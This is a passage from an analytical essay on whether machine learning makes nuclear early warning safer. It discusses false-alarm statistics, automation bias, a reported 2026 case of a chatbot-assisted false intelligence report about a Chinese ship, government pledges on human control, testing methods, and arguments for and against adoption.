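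Real events make up one in 1,201 of the Space Force's tracks, or one in 241 after filtering. Both rates are lower than that of any target in Wolfe's experiment. The filter might help crews notice real events by making them less rare, but its own mistakes would be very hard to find. In the earlier example of a filter that misses one missile in ten, only about one rejected track in 9,500 was a missile. A person who checked all the rejected tracks would probably miss some of the missiles.

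Airports add images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage so that screeners see targets more often and learn at once whether they missed one. Warning crews could get similar practice in a simulator, without the risks of putting test signals on live screens.

A lower false-alarm rate also makes people trust the remaining alarms more. Some of this added trust is justified, because each alarm is more likely to be real, but trust could rise further than the evidence supports. The six American threat assessment conferences described earlier, all of them false alarms, came an average of 426 days apart. An officer in a three-year post could expect two or three, and would learn that such alarms are usually wrong.

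If a network reduced that rate to one false alarm every 30 years, about 90 per cent of officers would complete a three-year posting without seeing one. If the chance of an attack on any day were still one in a million, an alarm would have about a 1 per cent chance of being real, up from 0.04 per cent. An officer who had watched the system correctly identify hundreds of ordinary launches might believe the alarm anyway, because it is easy to assume that a system that is reliable at identifying missiles is also reliable at identifying attacks.

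Too many false alarms are also dangerous because officers may start to ignore them. With fewer false tracks, crews have more time to examine each one that remains. The sensible response is to reduce false alarms while training crews on realistic ones in exercises, so that an officer's first false attack report doesn't come during a crisis.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN reported that the American military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report written with the help of AI. The incident involved an analyst using a chatbot, not a missile-warning system, but it is a useful example of how people handle a machine's mistake as it moves up a chain of command.

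*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) says the report circulated in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, and claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong. The analyst also had AI write up this conclusion in the usual form of an intelligence report, which apparently made it look like ordinary analysis.

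The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four anonymous sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air. Officials called off the operation after they examined the underlying intelligence more closely and found the chatbot's error. One source said the report had "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

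Accounts differ on who caught the mistake. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst at Special Operations Command, while Schuler and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) credit officials who reviewed the intelligence. The second account is more likely, because the analyst was the one who had used the chatbot.

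The military did not immediately comment, and the public evidence comes from one news organisation's unnamed sources. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked that inspectors general be given unrestricted access to investigate. The senators also cited reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, in Iran. IANS notes that the material they released does not independently establish either failure.

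If CNN's account is right, people caught the error, but only after others had accepted it and acted on it. Adding people to the chain did not help while they all relied on the same report. They caught the error by going back to the original evidence, as officers did at NORAD in 1979 and 1980. A ship moves slowly enough for officials to do that. Missile-warning officers have only about three minutes before their first report, and they could check the original evidence only if the network had left it available.

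### What governments have promised

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This political commitment was the first such statement by the leaders of the United States and China, but it included no means of verification.

The American defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 followed in December. Section 1638 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. It lists three concerns: how weapon systems function, how crews validate messages from those in command, and the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". The list does not include the accuracy of the warning the president receives.

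In late 2025, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. More than 110 countries voted in favour, but the United States and Russia voted against. The resolution is not legally binding and does not set a technical standard for warning software.

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review came closest to covering the information behind a decision. It promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. The American promise seems to rule out an automatic attack assessment that no officer reviews. But it requires only that a person take part, not that the person have independent evidence or enough time to use it.

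Suppose a network mistakes sunlight on clouds for an attack and reports 99.9 per cent confidence. An officer approves the assessment, the president orders a launch and crews turn their keys. People would have made every decision, as all these commitments require, and they would still have fired missiles at a country that had not attacked.

These promises are still worth having, because software that could launch missiles by itself would remove the last chance to catch a mistake. But they cover only who decides, not what that person knows. Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that it is unclear what meaningful human control would be if leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or if AI has shortened decision time so much that they need it to keep up.

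### Testing people and software together

Testers can find out how well a crew catches a network's errors only by measuring the crew's performance with the network in use. Separate error rates for the network and the crew are not enough to predict how they will perform together. Suppose a network makes one false attack report a year and officers working without it recognise 99 per cent of false reports. Those rates imply that one false report will go undetected each century. But if officers recognise only 80 per cent when the network's reports show high confidence, one will go undetected every five years.

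A useful experiment would assign crews at random to work with or without the network and give both groups the same simulated events. Some would be attacks that the network misses, and others would be false alarms that it rates as almost certain attacks. Testers would record each crew's decision, the time it took and which evidence the officers examined. They would also need to include crews at the end of a night shift, because tired people may check less.

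Such tests would need many trials. Suppose crews wrongly accept 5 per cent of false alarms without the network and 10 per cent with it. Testers would need about 430 false alarms in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With 40 crews in each group, each crew would face about 11 false alarms. Adding crews would be better than giving each crew more alarms, because a crew's decisions are not independent of each other.

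But the more often testers present false alarms, the less realistic the test becomes. A crew that sees one in every exercise will start to expect them and may do much better than it would after ten quiet years. The rare-target experiments suggest the same problem with missed missiles. Testers could hide one network error in an eight-hour shift of about 70 ordinary tracks, but errors would still be far more common than in service, so the results would be a best case for how well crews catch them.

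Crews also behave differently when they know that nobody will die. Testers could make an exercise more convincing by not announcing its start, but they could not safely let officers believe that a real attack was under way, because someone might act on that belief. Presidents and their advisers would also have to take part, since they would have the least time to question the network's conclusions, but no experiment could reproduce the pressure they would be under.

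Tests like these could still show which displays work better. For example, a display could hide the network's score until officers have recorded their own judgement of the satellite and radar data. This would keep the score from influencing their first assessment, but it would use up some of the three minutes. Testers could measure whether this step prevents enough errors to justify the delay.

Engineers would have to repeat at least part of the joint test after each retraining, because a new version might make fewer mistakes but make them on tracks that look more convincing, so that crews catch a smaller share. If the old version made ten false attack reports in a set of tests and crews caught nine, one got through. If the new version makes five and crews catch three, two get through, even though the network made half as many false reports.

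## Would early warning be safer with machine learning or without it?

A warning system without machine learning also makes mistakes. Adding machine learning makes early warning safer only if officers and presidents then act on fewer false alarms without missing more real attacks.

Hardly anyone wants software to order a nuclear launch. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) describes a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in that decision. Two exceptions are Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who called for an automated response system based on AI because they thought new Russian and Chinese weapons left American leaders too little time (Reiner and Wehsener, 2019, *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*). There is more disagreement about software that helps people judge whether an attack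 is under way.

### The case for adoption

Supporters of machine learning point first to errors in current systems. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that technical failures caused several past false alarms and suggests that software could learn to recognise unusual readings from a faulty sensor. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, thought more advanced automation could reduce false alarms by giving officers more complete information.

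Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, draws the opposite lesson from the false alarm of November 1979, arguing that software relying only on sensor data would almost certainly have reported an attack, because a realistic simulation contains all the data that a real attack would produce. That depends on where the software gets its data. A network fed by NORAD's computers would probably have mistaken the simulation for an attack, but one connected directly to the satellites and radars would have had no missiles to detect.

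A second argument is that people can no longer keep up with the data. Agahi thinks analysts may struggle to process satellite, radar and intelligence data quickly enough in a crisis. Ground radars detect hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre at high speed, later than ballistic ones, and Hruby and Miller report that the Pentagon was considering dozens to hundreds of linked satellites to track them. People could not compare that many data streams in a few minutes without software, but the software need not use machine learning. Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, doubts that AI would do more than slightly improve a warning system that is already highly automated.

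The third argument, made by Horowitz (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, is that recognising a launch faster would give leaders longer to think and make a hasty response to a false warning less likely. In Blair's timetable, warning teams report about three minutes after the first detection, so even instant software could save no more than that before the first report. If it saved two minutes, a president might have nine minutes to deliberate instead of seven. But software can't make the radar confirm a launch sooner, because the missile first has to climb into the radar's view. Officers also use part of those three minutes to look at the data themselves, and skipping that check to save time would make a false alarm harder to catch.

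### The case for abstaining

Writing for the European Leadership Network before a 2023 meeting on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Alice Saltini proposed that all nine nuclear-armed states stop integrating neural networks into critical parts of NC3. She argued that nobody can fully explain a network's output, that networks can give wrong outputs with high confidence, that enemies can corrupt them, and that most of the training data would have to be synthetic.

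She illustrates the danger with an imaginary war over Taiwan in 2029. An American network with a perfect record on test launches reports a barrage of Chinese submarine missiles. The operator has no time for further checks, and the United States retaliates for an attack that never happened. The disaster also depends on leaders who are willing to launch on warning without independent confirmation, and they could make the same mistake with conventional software.

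Opponents can argue more generally that, because testing is limited, a network might remove most ordinary false alarms but add a rare, convincing kind that officers are less likely to recognise. Suppose senior officers now receive one false alarm a year and accept one in 1,000 as real. A network removes 80 per cent of these alarms but adds one of the new kind every century.

| System | False alarms reaching senior officers | Alarms wrongly accepted |
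|---|---|---|
| Present system | One a year | One in 1,000 years |
| With the network, if officers accept 1 in 10 of the new kind | About one every five years | One in about 830 years |
| With the network, if officers accept 1 in 100 of the new kind | About one every five years | One in about 3,300 years |

In this example the network makes warning safer only if officers wrongly accept fewer than 8 per cent of the new false alarms. Testers could estimate that share only from exercises, because the new alarms would occur once a century. Since a mistaken launch is irreversible, opponents think the burden of proof should fall on those who want to change the system. Supporters can reply that nobody has measured the corresponding figure for the present system either, and that keeping the present system also means accepting an unknown risk.

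Horowitz warns of a "trust gap", in which people still distrust a technology after it has become good enough to use. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, preferred muzzle-loading rifles to better designs that were already mature. But warning officers can't test a network on a real nuclear attack the way an army can test a rifle by firing it. Horowitz also accepts that a little excess distrust could help protect against automation bias in missile warning.

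It is unclear what would end a moratorium. Saltini first says it should last until the technology is "fully explainable", which might never happen. She later says it could end once states agree on robust criteria for using networks, or the networks become substantially easier to interpret and more reliable. The later version is more practical, but leaves open how reliable a network would have to be.

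Her precedent is the 1992 American moratorium on nuclear tests, which led to more use of computer simulation and helped win American support for a test-ban treaty. However, Lin argues that nobody could verify a ban on military AI. Other countries can detect most nuclear explosions and photograph missile silos by satellite, but they can't inspect software that way, and a government could disguise a program's purpose even from inspectors on site. This is a serious objection to a treaty but a weaker one to abstaining alone, because a government that keeps an unreliable network out of its own warning system avoids that network's false alarms whatever its rivals do.

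### Does competition lead to less testing?

A government may still fear falling behind. Reiner and Wehsener wrote in 2019 that America's adversaries were probably already adding new kinds of AI to their nuclear command systems and that the United States had to respond, but not by automating launch. Hruby and Miller quote Paul Scharre, who studies military autonomy, warning that a rush to field AI could become a "race to the bottom" on safety.

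Americans would be safer if Russia's warning system raised fewer false alarms, so a rival's better warning system is not a threat in itself. The pressure towards an arms race comes mainly from other uses of the same technology. Hruby and Miller describe a possible spiral in which Russia builds hypersonic missiles to get past American defences, the United States builds more sensors to track them, and the sensors produce so much data that analysts need AI. Similar sensors might then find mobile missiles before launch. Countries with small arsenals could respond by building more weapons or planning to launch on warning.

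Horowitz doubts that AI will soon make mobile launchers and submarines easy to destroy. An attacker would have to track many launchers at once and hit them before they moved, and tracking submarines would require advances in batteries and underwater communication as well as in AI. But leaders who fear losing these forces could become less cautious even if the threat is exaggerated.

In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues predicted that countries would be more willing to accept risky automation if they feared that a first strike would destroy their ability to retaliate. They contrasted American officials, who worry most about false alarms, with Chinese officials, who worry more about missing an attack. Horowitz made a similar argument in 2026, naming North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as countries that might be tempted. He thinks autocratic governments may also favour automation because it reduces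 their dependence on soldiers they don't trust. These are predictions from theory, and he says there is too little evidence to test them.

His newer argument is that the danger depends on how quickly AI improves. If it improves quickly, it may be reliable before armed forces depend on it, and if it improves slowly, they may not want it. He sees the greatest danger in between, when officials are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that still has serious faults. AI has improved greatly since 2019, which strengthens the case for using it where engineers can test it on real data. But improving the models doesn't produce recordings of a real nuclear attack, so officials could become more confident in AI attack assessment without much new evidence that it works.

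Automating launches could also make nuclear threats more effective. In *Out of the Loop* (2025), Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened NATO with nuclear weapons. All three surveys gave some evidence that people found the threat more credible, or were more willing to give in, if a computer would carry it out. The researchers call that evidence "somewhat inconsistent". In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), they warn that states might automate launches for this reason despite the danger. The surveys concern launch, not early warning, but a sensor error would be far more dangerous in an automated launch system. Hruby and Miller cite a suggestion that Perimeter, a Soviet system meant to ensure retaliation if the leadership was destroyed, could mistake a meteorite strike for an American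 attack.

Militaries also have reasons to be careful. Horowitz points out that they want their systems to work and that leaders don't like to give up control of nuclear weapons. American forces have also been slower to adopt AI because it is hard to validate. That caution may be weakening, since the Pentagon recently made cuts to its testing office and gave instructions to remove obstacles to AI. But there is no public evidence that competition has led any country to test its nuclear warning software less.

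In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024), Scharre and Michael Depp argued that AI could improve early warning if governments set clear rules, and feared "creeping automation" without them. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), they reported that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though work on cybersecurity for nuclear command was continuing. They also saw modest progress towards agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, with much still to do.

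Their update suggests that the Pentagon is not rushing to put AI into nuclear command. But an ordinary software upgrade can add a learned component without anyone treating it as a nuclear AI project, as may be happening with FORGE. That would fit their earlier fear of creeping automation.

Even without a verifiable ban, governments could share information. Horowitz suggests an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union made to avoid dangerous encounters between their navies. Countries would use it to discuss how they deploy machine-learning systems. This might reduce the fear that makes governments hurry, though it would not prevent a false alarm.

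### Keeping to hand-written rules

A country could automate more of its warning system with rules-based programs instead of neural networks. Their main advantage is that engineers can inspect them. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues considered machine learning too immature to work without human control in nuclear operations, but noted that rules-based programs had been used there for decades. Saltini's proposed moratorium would also leave such programs in place.

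The best reply is that a program that people can understand can still perform badly. In the infrared tests described earlier, one hand-written detector produced more than five times as many false-alarm pixels on unfamiliar images as a network did. Hruby and Miller add that writing rules takes a lot of work. Rules suit problems that engineers can describe exactly, such as a stuck sensor or the alignment of the sun with a satellite, but they suit faint signals in changing cloud much less well.

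A system without neural networks can also produce dangerous advice, even if its rules are clear, when the information fed into it is biased. Horowitz and colleagues describe VRYAN, a Cold War computer program that the KGB developed to compare Soviet and American strength so that leaders would know when they needed to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to submit reports that fitted their leaders' belief that the United States wanted the ability to win with a first strike, and the program's results then reinforced that belief.

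With either kind of software, designers can reduce the danger by having the system report what its sensors measured instead of what the measurements might mean. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that the Soviet system in 1983 could have reported a "flash" instead of a "launch". In a 2024 article, Scharre and Depp similarly prefer "fueling" to "preparing to launch". An officer then has to interpret the report, which takes extra time but makes the uncertainty harder to overlook.

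### Software that argues an alarm is false

Sankaran proposes using AI to look for evidence that an attack is not happening. He argues that the current system helps with information overload but does little for leaders who fear starting a war by mistake. His algorithm would train on past false alerts and check each new alarm from several perspectives. It is meant to do what Petrov did in 1983, and what Leonard Perroots, an American general, did the same year when he chose not to raise the alert level in response to unusual Soviet military activity.

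Restraint was right in both cases, but they are a biased sample. American officers also had an innocent explanation for the aircraft approaching Pearl Harbor, and that attack was real. A program that could find an innocent explanation for every alarm would be useless, so its value depends on how often it would find one for a real attack.

Suppose an alarm in a crisis is 91 per cent likely to be real, as in the earlier example. The program finds a plausible innocent explanation for 90 per cent of false alarms and 10 per cent of real attacks. If it finds one, the probability of an attack falls to about 53 per cent, which is a good reason to wait and check. If it doesn't, the probability rises to about 99 per cent.

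The second result could be dangerous. The program would find no explanation for a false alarm whose cause nobody had foreseen, so leaders could become almost certain of an attack that was not happening. Officers should therefore check any explanation the program gives, and should not take the lack of one as confirmation of an attack.

Training a model is another obstacle, because serious false alarms are rare and have had very different causes, including a faulty chip, a simulation and a falling rocket body. The Space Force has thousands of ordinary false tracks a month, but few resemble an alarm that would reach a president. A simpler version in ordinary code might work better. In seconds, it could check whether a test was running, whether the sun was in line with a satellite, and whether the screens matched the sensors' records, then show officers the evidence. It would miss unforeseen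 causes too, but people would be unlikely to mistake a short checklist for a complete investigation.

### Which uses would be acceptable?

Many writers take a position between adopting AI generally and not using it at all. Hruby and Miller rank uses of AI in nuclear systems by risk, benefit and effect on stability. They consider improving the security and reliability of communications the safest and most beneficial use, and automated retaliation the most dangerous. They place early warning and decision-support software in between. They think using AI with today's warning sensors would probably be stabilising if governments managed the risks, but they are less sure about its effects with large new sensor networks.

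They don't restrict AI to uses where people can recover from an error, but they say a warning system should be understandable and continuously tested. They also say that neither suitable systems nor methods for testing them existed in 2021. By that standard, no country was then ready to use AI for early warning.

Lin's criteria come closer to requiring that errors be recoverable. Using AI is less risky if mistakes do little harm, a similar commercial use exists, and people have time to review the output and can compare it with a known right answer. The risk is also lower if the rest of the system can work without the AI and a separate safeguard can limit the damage. Lin doesn't combine these criteria into a score, but thinks a use makes more sense the more of them it meets. Judging an enemy's intentions meets them poorly because there may be no clear right answer to compare the output with.

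One objection is that errors in many low-risk components can add up. Reiner and Wehsener identified 99 American nuclear command systems from public sources and judged about 39 per cent plausible candidates for deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. They applied that share to the highest estimate of the total number of systems and got more than 93 candidates. If 93 components each worked correctly 99.9 per cent of the time and failed independently, at least one would be wrong about 9 per cent of the time. Many of the candidates handle radio communications, so most such errors would not create a false attack report. But approving each component separately would not show what happens when an error in one affects the next.

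The main uses of machine learning in early warning differ in how much harm an error would do, whether anyone could notice the error in time, and whether enough real data exist to test the software.

| Use | Cost of an error | Could anyone notice in time? | Real data for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking tracks as unlikely to be missiles | Crews may pay too little attention to a real missile | Often, because the track stays on the screen | Many false tracks, fewer real missiles |
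| Hiding those tracks | Crews don't see a real missile | Only if another sensor detects it | The same |
| Detecting sensor faults | Crews shut off a working sensor or trust a faulty one | Usually in peacetime, but less easily during an attack | Plenty of normal operation, few serious failures |
| Recognising missile types | Officers misjudge what is coming | Sometimes, once radar has measured its path | Good for types launched often, poor for new ones |
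| Assessing whether an attack is under way | A mistaken launch, or no response to a real attack | Perhaps not within a few minutes | None from real nuclear attacks |

The first two uses, marking a track and hiding it, could rely on the same network with the same weights. Only the display differs, but marking is much safer. Governments therefore can't decide whether a network is acceptable by examining the network alone. They also need to control later changes to how crews use it, since someone could switch from marking tracks to hiding them to save work.

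The pattern of the filter's errors matters as much as their number. If it missed 10 per cent of missiles at random, about 180 missiles from a 200-missile attack would still appear on the screen. But if it missed every missile of one new type, an attack using only that type could fail to appear at all.

Fault-detection software would be safer if it could prompt a check but not disconnect a sensor. Using software to recognize missiles is easier to justify for familiar missiles if officers can still see the measurements behind the software's label.

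Attack assessment does worst on all three questions. Scharre and Depp (2024) raise the idea of requiring two independent AI systems, with different algorithms and training data, to guard against deception and unreliable software. But both systems would have to learn about attacks largely from simulations, so they could make the same errors.

How dangerous an error is also depends on a country's weapons. Lin notes that a country without silo-based missiles would not need to launch them on warning, though he takes no position on whether the United States should give up its own. If the country's other forces could survive a first strike, its leaders would have time to discover that an attack assessment was false before firing. The error would still be dangerous, because leaders might raise alert levels and alarm a rival.
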